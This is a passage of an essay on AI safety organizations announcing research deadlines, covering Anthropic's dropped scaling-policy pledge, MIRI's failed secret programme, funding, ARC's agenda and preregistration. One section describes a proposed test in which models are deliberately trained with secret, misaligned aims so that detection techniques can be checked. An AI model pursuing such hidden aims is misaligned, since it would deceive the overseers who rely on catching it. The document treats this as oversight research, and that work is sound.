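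Karnofsky guessed that the complaints about reliance had some truth to them, but he was surprised by how few specifics he had seen about who promised what to whom, and who had made important plans because of those promises.

### How much of this has anyone shown?

Anthropic's 2023 wording and Hubinger's comments are public, and they show that at least one of its researchers defended the policy as a firm commitment. Habryka's account of private conversations depends on his memory. The most useful evidence comes from Drake Thomas, an Anthropic employee who supports version 3.0, because an employee has little reason to concede the following points unless he believes them. He wrote that the company's early text and many employees' statements had made the commitments look much more ironclad than they were, and that this showed "pretty poor judgement". He included himself in the criticism. He thought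 talk of staying behind the frontier had mattered more for recruitment, but that the scaling policy had "definitely played some role".

Thomas accepted only part of the case against his employer. He thought the quotation from Hubinger was a poor example because it wasn't about how binding the policy was. He also disagreed that the company had undermined regulation, since one purpose of trying rules voluntarily is to find out which ones would make bad law.

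Nobody has shown how many people relied on the pledge or how much they lost. Researchers could ask people who joined Anthropic between 2023 and 2025 what they had believed about a pause and whether they would have taken the job without the pledge, though people who felt misled might overstate its influence. Until someone does such research, Karnofsky is right that the evidence about careers is thin. But the harm wasn't necessarily small, because people seldom publish their reasons for taking a job.

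His argument about merits also doesn't address the complaint about reliance. A company might persuade someone to move to another city for a job, then cancel the job because the market has collapsed. Cancelling may be the best decision available, but the person has still paid for the move. Similarly, Anthropic could be right to drop the pledge and still have wronged people by encouraging them to depend on it.

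Anthropic could have reduced this harm by announcing that the pledge was under review. According to Thomas, staff could see early discussion of something like version 3.0 in January 2025, thirteen months before the public learned of the change. For most of that time, someone outside could have accepted a job at Anthropic, or defended the company to a sceptical friend, because of a pledge that people inside were already discussing replacing. Karnofsky says he wishes the change had come much faster. An earlier announcement would have brought some bad press sooner, but it would have spared some people a decision they might regret.

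### Who pays?

Anthropic lost trust, at least among the people who follow it most closely. When Thomas wrote soon afterwards that the company was "committed" to a new form of risk reporting, Habryka objected to the word, and thezvi suggested "intending" instead. One reader of thezvi's post no longer took any of Anthropic's corporate statements at face value. Anthropic recruits from this group, so their opinions matter, but there is no published evidence that it lost customers or struggled to hire.

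The same reader was distressed that people were attacking Anthropic for breaking safety promises more than they attacked OpenAI, which the reader thought laughed at the idea of safety. This may be a general problem with punishing broken promises through reputation. The most trusted organizations have the most to lose, so a careful lab may promise nothing, while a lab like xAI can miss a date with almost no damage to its reputation.

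A miss hurts some staff more than others. Thomas described something like mourning for the spirit of the original policy, and some employees had personally assured friends that the company would pause. Habryka has less sympathy for senior employees, who he says gained social acceptance for their work and are now worth tens of millions of dollars or more. A junior researcher who turned down another job because of the pledge would have a stronger complaint. OpenAI's broken promise also hurt its Superalignment researchers, who lost their team.

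Of the possible harms from a missed deadline, harm to the field of AI safety is the most debated and has the least evidence behind it. Gallagher expects other companies to do the same if even the most safety-conscious one minimizes its commitments. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a long-standing critic of AI companies, said that as far as he could recall, every company that had promised to take an expensive safety measure later had backed out when the time came, with one partial exception. People who believe this will put less trust in the next promise, even if the organization making it intends to keep it.

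Missed dates could also make people doubt warnings about AI. If researchers say they will solve alignment by 2027 and don't, a politician might conclude that they are bad at forecasting and ignore their warnings. The more logical conclusion would be that the problem is harder than the researchers thought, so the danger is greater. Nobody seems to have tested which conclusion people draw.

A broken promise can even make a warning more convincing. Chris Painter of METR took Anthropic's new policy as more evidence that society is unprepared for catastrophic risks from AI, because the company's methods for assessing danger weren't keeping up with its models. Gallagher uses the same episode to argue that companies shouldn't write the standards they are judged by. Karnofsky agrees that regulators can't leave safety to the companies, and thinks a policy that makes this obvious at least gives them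 an accurate picture.

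## Do nonprofits face the same choice as frontier labs?

A nonprofit has less to gain than a frontier lab from announcing a research date, and missing that date can hurt it more. OpenAI could dissolve its Superalignment team and go on selling ChatGPT, but a small research nonprofit may have based most of its work on one idea. It also answers mainly to its funders, who can ask about progress and decline to renew a grant whether or not there is a public date.

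The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit founded in 2000, was writing about the alignment problem years before OpenAI or Anthropic existed. In 2018 it made most of its research secret, the opposite of announcing a deadline. Two years later it reported that its main line of research had largely failed.

### What MIRI had at stake

MIRI expected to spend slightly more than $7.4 million in 2020. According to MIRI's *2020 updates and strategy* (2020), the grantmaker Open Philanthropy gave it $4.38 million that year, about 59% of its expected spending. MIRI had no product to sell and started the year with enough cash for 1.2 to 1.4 years. If it had missed a public deadline and lost Open Philanthropy's support as a result, it would have had about a year to find the money elsewhere or shrink.

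MIRI also had no customers to reassure and no new model to defend to regulators. It still had to impress donors and recruits, but it could do that, and even overpromise, without announcing a date. In *2018 Update* (Soares, 2018), its executive director, Nate Soares, invited software engineers to join a new research programme. He wrote that none of the staff expected the research "to die soon" and that some hoped it would open a way to attack every basic alignment problem.

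Public targets were useful at Anthropic because the safety staff needed help from departments with other priorities. MIRI expected to have a research team of 20 by February 2020 and described its management structure as pretty flat, so it would have had few colleagues to win over with a public date.

### Why MIRI stopped publishing

MIRI thought it was working against a deadline. It wanted to resolve enough confusion about alignment for people to think clearly about the risks before AI became capable of causing a catastrophe. But Soares was quite uncertain about when that would happen.

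The new programme looked for alternatives to gradient descent, the method that trains today's neural networks through many small corrections. MIRI hoped to find methods that were transparent and easier to align from the start. Soares announced that MIRI would keep most results internal unless it specifically decided to release them.

One reason was that nobody could know in advance which of MIRI's results would be dangerous. Soares contrasted interval arithmetic with probability theory. Interval arithmetic, or calculating with upper and lower bounds, makes answers more trustworthy but no faster to compute. If MIRI's insights were like that, it should share them widely. Probability theory became part of the foundation of modern machine learning, and an insight of that kind could help people build powerful AI sooner.

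Secrecy was also supposed to speed up the research. Staff said they held back from ideas that might be dangerous, and that they thought more freely at closed retreats. Soares added that explaining half-formed ideas to outsiders took time and did them little good. He accepted that the policy would make it harder to hire people, get useful criticism and persuade donors, and he expected these drawbacks to be substantial.

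MIRI could have kept its research secret and still announced when it hoped to have a result. But a date would have brought back some of the pressure it was trying to escape, which was to justify its ideas to a wide audience.

### The scores that left out the main research

For several years, MIRI publicly predicted how much progress it would make in each research area, then graded itself, on a scale from 1 (limited) to 5 (sizable). The table in MIRI's *2018 research plans and predictions* (2018) lists each prediction followed by its grade.

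| Research area | 2015 | 2016 | 2017 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning about unproven mathematics and about a world that contains the reasoner | 3, 5 | 5, 5 | 2, 2 |
| Decision theory | 3, 3 | 3, 3 | 3, 3 |
| Trusting systems smarter than oneself | 3, 3 | 1, 4 | 1, 4 |
| Tolerating errors in an AI's design | 3, 1 | 3, 1 | 1, 2 |
| Specifying what people value | 1, 1 | 3, 2 | 1, 1 |

Eight of the 15 predictions were exactly right, four were too low and three were too high. In 2018 MIRI merged most of the last three areas into one. Under the new grouping, six of nine predictions were right and none was too high. MIRI warned readers that the merger made its 2016 predictions look better than they were, but a less candid organization could have kept quiet about it.

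These scores left out research that MIRI did not expect to publish soon. This secret programme became MIRI's largest focus but never received a public score.

### From "slower than we'd like" to failure

MIRI did tell its supporters that progress was slow. MIRI's *2018 in review* (2019) called progress on the new work steady and significant, but significantly slower than staff would like, partly because of the usual difficulties of software development. In a December 2019 fundraising post (MIRI, 2019), Soares said he was disappointed and had expected more exciting results by then, though he still expected to see some "reasonably soon".

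The same post reported that MIRI had nearly met a goal that did have a deadline. At the end of 2017, MIRI set out to hire around ten research staff in two years. It had hired eight, with a ninth due in February. New hires are easy to count, but MIRI wanted them to speed up its research, which was behind. A donor who looked only at the goal with a deadline would have thought MIRI was doing well.

Individual donors were giving less. MIRI's *Our 2019 Fundraiser Review* (2020) records that the campaign raised $601,120 against a target of $1 million, down from $947,000 in 2018 and $2.5 million in 2017. Several donors had said they disagreed with the secrecy or lacked the information to compare MIRI with other charities. MIRI listed seven other possible causes, including cryptocurrency prices and a change in US tax law, and didn't know how much each mattered.

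In December 2020 Soares wrote that the project had "largely failed", meaning that he and Eliezer Yudkowsky no longer had enough hope in it to make it their main work. He wasn't sure whether they had carried it out badly, the problem was too hard or the theory was wrong. Some staff left, some tried to rescue parts of the work and others moved to new experiments. MIRI promised more news as its plans became firmer but gave no date. Its next strategy update (MIRI, 2024) came about three years later and set out a shift towards policy and public outreach.

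### How the grants worked as deadlines

Open Philanthropy, which Karnofsky then ran, had found MIRI hard to judge from the start. Before making a grant in 2016, it had outside experts (four technical advisers, including Amodei, and eight academics) assess recent papers that MIRI considered among its best. One programme officer also spent about 100 hours trying to understand the research. They concluded that the output was about what an intelligent but unsupervised graduate student might produce in one to three years.

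Open Philanthropy therefore decided against granting $1.5 million a year and gave $500,000 instead. It also said it would probably reassess MIRI in two years. To renew the grant then, it would probably need a clearer case that the research was relevant, impressive results from a newer machine-learning agenda, or some other new benefit. These conditions were loose, but MIRI knew roughly when it would have to make its case and what might count.

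In October 2017, before the two years were up, Open Philanthropy gave MIRI $3.75 million over three years. It did so largely because an outstanding machine-learning researcher had written a very positive review of one MIRI result, logical induction, which is a way to assign sensible probabilities to mathematical statements that nobody has yet proved. Open Philanthropy was still sceptical of MIRI's research, based on the balance of its advisers' opinions.

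In February 2019, before that grant had run out, Open Philanthropy made another two-year grant, which eventually came to about $2.65 million. It saw the basic pros and cons much as before and set the amount by combining the judgments of a committee. In April 2020, MIRI (2020) announced its largest grant to date, $7.7 million over two years, also from Open Philanthropy. MIRI reported the failure eight months later.

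A grant period is a weak deadline if the funder keeps adding money before it ends, because the end date no longer forces a decision. After 2017 Open Philanthropy never reached the point of having to choose between making a new grant and letting the old one lapse. It may have had good reasons, since it is hard to recruit researchers with money that could stop within months.

During the 2016 review, MIRI presented its logical induction result privately to two of the reviewers, because the work was still unpublished and MIRI wanted it kept confidential. A funder could use the same arrangement to check a secret project against a private deadline.

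### Would an announced date have shown the failure sooner?

If MIRI had said in November 2018 that it would produce one major result on a core alignment problem by the end of 2019, with a named outside researcher as the judge, it would have missed that deadline by Soares's own account. It would then have had to report a failure four months before its largest grant. Instead, it told donors that results should come "reasonably soon", which set no deadline.

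The missed deadline would not have revealed anything hidden, because Soares admitted his disappointment the same month. It would mainly have prompted donors, and perhaps MIRI itself, to ask whether to continue. Stopping earlier could have saved at most a year of work. MIRI spent about $7.4 million in 2020, though some of that paid for other research and for moving staff during the pandemic.

Stopping on the date might also have been a mistake. Soares told donors that years can pass between sizeable results in this kind of research, and the history of logical induction offers some support for that claim. In 2016 Open Philanthropy's reviewers found most of the work they examined unimpressive. About a year later, one expert's enthusiasm for logical induction was enough to bring forward a much larger grant.

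It is also hard to say what the judge should have looked for. Before the 2016 review, MIRI predicted that the reviewers probably wouldn't be impressed, whether or not it had made substantial progress. If that was right, a bad review was almost no evidence against MIRI, and a reviewer's verdict that it had missed a deadline would have been equally weak evidence. Soares thought that the kind of insights MIRI was seeking tend to sound obvious once stated. Researchers who had to satisfy such a judge might have chosen a flashier problem.

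But MIRI's prediction also made its work very hard to criticize. If neither reviewers nor practical demonstrations could show that the work was failing, only MIRI's own researchers could, and they had the most reason to keep hoping. They eventually stopped because they thought they were moving too slowly given how soon AGI might arrive. An announced date would probably have brought that decision forward by months at most, and only if MIRI had been willing to treat missing the date as a reason to stop.

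### A public plan without a deadline

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) is a nonprofit that tries to explain why neural networks behave as they do and use those explanations to catch misalignment. In October 2024 it published an interactive diagram of its research problems, with arrows showing which solutions should help with which other problems. For some problems ARC has to solve every subproblem, and for others any one is enough.

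ARC's odds depend heavily on whether it needs to solve every subproblem or just one. Suppose there are three subproblems, each with an independent 30% chance of success. ARC has a 2.7% chance of success if it needs all three (0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3) and about a 66% chance if any one is enough (1 − 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7). A map of how the subproblems fit together shows readers where a single failure would make the plan fail, even if the map has no dates.

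David Matolcsi, a former ARC researcher, looked for such places in *Obstacles in ARC's agenda*. One was capacity allocation, which means deciding how to divide a limited computing budget between explaining different parts of a model's behaviour. He thought ARC could not explain anything interesting without solving it, and that nobody knew how. Someone later replied to his post that ARC's plan had become much more concrete and no longer seemed to need capacity allocation. ARC had recommended Matolcsi's posts on its blog.

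MIRI's outside critics could not have had this exchange about its secret programme, because they didn't know its steps. But ARC's plan has changed so much that it would be hard to say whether the 2024 version succeeded. In a newer account of its research, ARC said that much of what it now considers central appears in neither the diagram nor Matolcsi's critique. A deadline for one of the 2024 subproblems might now cover work ARC no longer needs.

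In *Returning to ARC*, ARC's returning executive director planned to spend the next six months mainly on pushing the research forward, and called it "an ambitious bet". This is a plan for one person's working time. Outsiders could check whether the director stayed, but not whether the bet had succeeded.

### Which arguments change?

Safety-washing is much less of a worry for nonprofits like MIRI and ARC, which had no frontier models that a reassuring date could have helped excuse. A confident date from a nonprofit could still do some harm if lawmakers or labs took it as a sign that somebody else was about to solve alignment.

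Accountability matters about as much for nonprofits as for frontier labs, but it takes a different form. A large funder can read secret work and set private conditions, so it doesn't need a public date. Small donors, job applicants and other researchers can't, so they would gain most from a public date. MIRI's last fundraiser before the failure drew on more than 259 donors, few of whom could have arranged a private review.

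Discoveries are equally hard to schedule at nonprofits and frontier labs, and both are tempted to work on whatever is easiest to show. A nonprofit may be more tempted if its next grant depends on the result. OpenAI avoided some of this problem in its Superalignment grants by asking for very little reporting.

A missed deadline also threatens a larger share of a nonprofit's work than of a lab's, so the nonprofit has a stronger motive to hide it. MIRI reported its failure anyway, though no public deadline required it to. Open Philanthropy's grants were due to cover roughly 60% of MIRI's expected budget for 2020 and 2021, and MIRI held no formal fundraiser that winter, so it did not have to persuade donors to give in the same month it told them the bad news. Funders who want honest reports of failure could make them due well before the money runs out.

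## If a date is announced, how should it be written?

An organization that announces a date should name a small result, state its odds of reaching it, and let someone else judge the outcome. If the research could easily fail, the organization should promise to report its findings by the date, not to succeed.

### When is a date worth announcing?

A simple rule compares four rough estimates. *B* is the benefit of announcing, such as recruits and urgency. *m* is the chance of missing the date, and *C* is the cost of a miss. *D* is distortion, the harm that results when researchers chase whatever the date rewards, and the organization pays it even if it succeeds. The organization should announce the date if

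*B* > *m* × *C* + *D*

With invented values of *B* = 3, *C* = 5 and *D* = 1, the chance of success must exceed 60%. If stating the odds honestly halves *C*, the harm from a miss, to 2.5, the chance of success need only exceed 20%.

Honest wording may also make the announcement less impressive. If this lowers *B* from 3 to 2 while the wording halves *C*, the required chance of success goes back up to 60%. The wording therefore helps most when the benefit comes from coordinating staff, who need to know the target but don't need to be impressed by it.

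The rule leaves out harm to other people. If missing the date would also harm recruits who relied on it by 3 points, the total harm is 8 and the chance of success must exceed 75%. The rule also uses the organization's own estimate of *m* without adjusting it, although people tend to underestimate how long their work will take. It compares announcing only with doing nothing, when the organization could choose something in between.

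### What each design choice buys

An organization is more likely to meet a deadline for a narrow deliverable, and the result is easier to judge. For example, Anthropic wants to automate investigations of attacks on its systems, but its first efforts cover only potential cyber attacks on some of its products. A narrow target is also easier to hit without achieving its purpose, so the organization should state the purpose next to the target.

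A stated probability should be a percentage, because one reader might take "moderate confidence" as 40% and another as 75%. The announcement should also state whether the date is a goal or a commitment, and who may change it. In a comment on LessWrong's copy of *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Karnofsky's explanation of Anthropic's new policy, a critic wrote that staff describing the old policy should have said that the company kept the full right to change its policies and made no promises about how it would treat them in future. That wording would have impressed fewer people, but nobody could have mistaken it for a binding promise.

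Short deadlines let an organization announce only the part of a project it can foresee. In February 2026 Anthropic promised only to choose and begin one to three ambitious security projects by 1 April, and to set further goals for each. A project with several stages can fail the 60% test even when each stage passes it on its own. But a series of small successes can hide the fact that the hardest stage has no date.

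An organization can promise resources more easily than discoveries because it controls its resources. It should state the amount in units that an outsider could check, such as chip-hours per quarter or full-time researchers. However, a lab could meet this kind of pledge and still produce poor research.

The announcement should name who is accountable for the goal. Naming a post is safer than naming a person, since OpenAI's announcement named Sutskever and Leike, who both left within a year. Anthropic has committed to maintaining the position of Responsible Scaling Officer, whose duties include ensuring that the work has sufficient resources. When one officer leaves, the next inherits the duty. The organization should also say who is responsible while the post is vacant.

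### Fixing the test in advance

In preregistration, researchers publish their hypotheses and methods before they collect data, so that they can't quietly change the hypotheses to fit the results. A lab that publishes its test of success before doing the research makes the same kind of promise.

Researchers often don't keep to their plans. The Transmitter's *Null and Noteworthy* reports that, in one analysis, only 15 of 92 preregistered studies that led to papers had fully followed their plans. In *Preregistration of Psychology Meta Analyses* (2025), all 100 preregistered meta-analyses (studies that combine earlier results) departed from their plans. The median was nine departures, and most went undisclosed.

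In *Effectiveness of Preregistration in Psychology*, van den Akker, van Assen and colleagues matched 193 preregistered studies with 193 similar studies that were not. They found no sign that preregistration reduced the share of statistically significant results, which it should do if it stops researchers from massaging their data. The preregistered studies did have much larger samples, about 960 on average, compared with 537. Writing a plan may have made researchers prepare better, or careful researchers may be more likely to preregister.

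Registered reports are stricter. According to *Practical routes to preregistration*, a journal reviews the plan before any data exist and agrees to publish the paper whatever the results. Researchers can then make only minor changes to it, with the editor's approval. More than 300 journals offer the format.

*An Excess of Positive Results* compared 71 registered reports with 152 ordinary psychology papers. The first hypothesis was supported in 96% of the ordinary papers but only 44% of the registered reports. Researchers may choose registered reports for ideas they already doubt, which would explain some of the gap. But a difference this large suggests that ordinary papers leave out many failures.

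The stricter format doesn't seem to make research dull, either. *Questionable Research Practices, Low Statistical Power, and Other Obstacles to Replicability* describes a study in which 353 researchers rated 29 registered reports and 57 ordinary papers. The registered reports scored much higher for rigour and about the same for novelty and creativity.

The difference between the two formats matters for AI labs. A lab that writes and grades its own test is like an author who has only preregistered. It needs someone in the editor's role who must approve the test and any changes to it, and who judges the result. Leike told Filan that his team was badly placed to audit OpenAI's models because it wasn't independent of the company. "It's so easy to convince yourself of all kinds of things," he said, when you have an incentive to believe them.

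For goals whose results it can't publish, Anthropic could use the rules it already has for outside reviewers of its Risk Reports. It asks those reviewers to publish their comments within 30 days and, apart from protecting confidential information, doesn't restrict what they can criticize. Few groups have the expertise to do these reviews, so a lab would probably have to reserve them for its most important goals.

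### Publish or explain

In a publish-or-explain goal, an organization promises to publish either a result or its reasons for not having one. Anthropic's goal on the pace of AI development, due on 15 January 2027, takes this form. The company set it because it thinks automated AI research could make progress too fast for governments and safety researchers to keep up.

A commitment to report on the work by a set date, whatever the result, suits uncertain research because almost any organization can write an honest account of its attempt by January, even though none can guarantee a discovery by then. It also reduces the temptation to exaggerate a weak result, since a negative answer meets the goal too. Registered reports have the same advantage.

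Under the rule, a publish-or-explain deadline can be worth announcing when an ordinary target isn't. With the original numbers, an ordinary target fails for a project with a 30% chance of success, because the expected harm of 3.5 plus the distortion of 1 exceeds the benefit of 3. Suppose a publish-or-explain version brings only half the benefit, 1.5, but has a 5% chance of a miss and a distortion of 0.5. Its total harm is 0.75, which is less than the benefit.

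If an organization sets a goal of publishing either a result or an explanation by a certain date, it could meet the goal with a paragraph saying its priorities had changed. It should specify in advance what an explanation has to contain, such as what the team tried, how many people worked on it, what they learned and what would make them try again. Readers should also notice if the organization explains every time and never publishes a result.

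When Anthropic retired its alignment goal in October 2026, it said it would publish more of its thinking "in the future", which could mean any time. With little extra work, it could have promised to publish by March either a new alignment goal or an explanation of why it couldn't find a good one.

### Rewriting OpenAI's goal

In 2023, OpenAI announced a goal to "solve the core technical challenges of superintelligence alignment in four years". It could have used Leike's intermediate stages to turn this into dated goals. The tests and numbers in the version below are invented. The odds are based on a 70% chance of success at each of the 2025 and 2026 stages and a 20% chance at the last.

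| Date | Goal | Test, fixed in July 2023 | Stated chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every quarter from October 2023 | Give alignment research one-sixteenth of the compute pledged for four years | An outside accountant confirms the chip-hours | 95% |
| July 2025 | Have techniques that reveal whether an automated researcher is trustworthy | Outsiders build 20 models, 10 of them secretly misaligned. OpenAI finds at least 8 and wrongly accuses no more than 1 | 70% |
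| July 2026 | Have an automated researcher that can do most alignment tasks | Outsiders set 100 secret tasks, and judge its work as good as a professional's on at least 80. It also passes the 2025 test | 49% |
| July 2027 | Publish a solution, or explain what remains unsolved | A panel named in 2023 judges whether the evidence is convincing | 10% for a solution, 95% for one or the other |

The 2025 test adapts OpenAI's plan to deliberately train misaligned models and check whether its techniques catch them. To do this safely, Leike wanted to give the models harmless secret aims, such as persuading someone to say a certain catchphrase. The test covers only part of what he wanted by 2025, because detecting a misaligned model is easier than building an aligned one.

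The 2026 tasks should test judgement about alignment, such as what experiment to run after reading a new paper, rather than ordinary machine-learning engineering. The goal should also include a minimum score on engineering tasks, to allow for the delay that Leike expected if AI models were too weak. If no model reached that score by January 2026, OpenAI would announce a one-year delay.

With the original numbers, a goal needs a 60% chance of success to be announced as a target, so OpenAI should have announced only the compute goal and the 2025 goal as targets. The 2026 goal would also qualify if honest wording halved the harm from missing it. A full solution by 2027 would not qualify either way, so it belongs in the publish-or-explain form.

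This version loses most of the original's appeal. One sentence about solving a great scientific problem can make a successful researcher consider changing fields, but a table that gives a solution a 10% chance probably can't. Journalists would find the table harder to report, and critics could announce a failure every quarter instead of once in 2027.

The tests could also become outdated. OpenAI expected its research priorities to "evolve substantially" and thought it would probably add new areas. Its researchers might have spent early 2025 preparing for a blind test that no longer measured what worried them most. The outside judges should therefore be able to approve a new test if OpenAI publishes both tests and the reason for the change.

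OpenAI could have kept some of the excitement by stating its ambition to solve the whole problem, without a date, and putting the table underneath. Recruits would still have seen the team's purpose.

### Alternatives to a public date

An internal date can create much of the urgency of a public one without the risk of public embarrassment. Suppose it brings 2 of the 3 points of benefit, causes the same distortion and does no harm if missed. Its net benefit is then 1 point. With the original numbers, a public date does better only if the chance of success is above 80%. This is a good reason to keep a date private when the work mainly needs a manager's attention, or when publishing the date would help attackers or spur rivals.

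Outsiders can't check whether an organization meets an internal date, and the people who set it can move it without telling anyone. An organization can partly fix this by giving the date to its board, a major funder or a trusted reviewer, who should have permission to tell the public if the organization drops the goal.

Dated progress reports have no target to miss. Anthropic's regular Risk Reports, for example, must describe the company's models as they were no more than 30 days before publication. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Karnofsky says that writing Anthropic's 2025 report on safeguards was useful because the company had to gather information from many of its parts, which showed staff where its defences were weakest. He also thinks it is easier to be candid in a report when no particular conclusion would force the company to stop work.

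Such reports suit exploratory research, where any target would be a guess. But readers can't easily tell from them whether progress is slow or normal. A reader who learns that a tool finds 40% of planted flaws doesn't know whether the team had hoped for 20% or 80%. Repeating the same measurements in every report would at least show the trend.

A lab can publish forecasts of how likely it is to succeed by a given date. It might give a 10% chance of solving alignment by 2027 and a 40% chance by 2032, and update the figures each year. Governments could plan around these forecasts more safely than around a goal, because a forecast would reflect what the lab believed instead of what it hoped. Outsiders could also score the forecasts once the dates had passed.

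A forecast puts no pressure on the lab to do the work. A lab that predicted slow progress on alignment could make its forecast come true by moving the researchers to another project. Forecasts are more useful when the lab also states how many people and chips it assumed the work would have, so that a reader can tell whether the problem turned out to be hard or the lab stopped trying.
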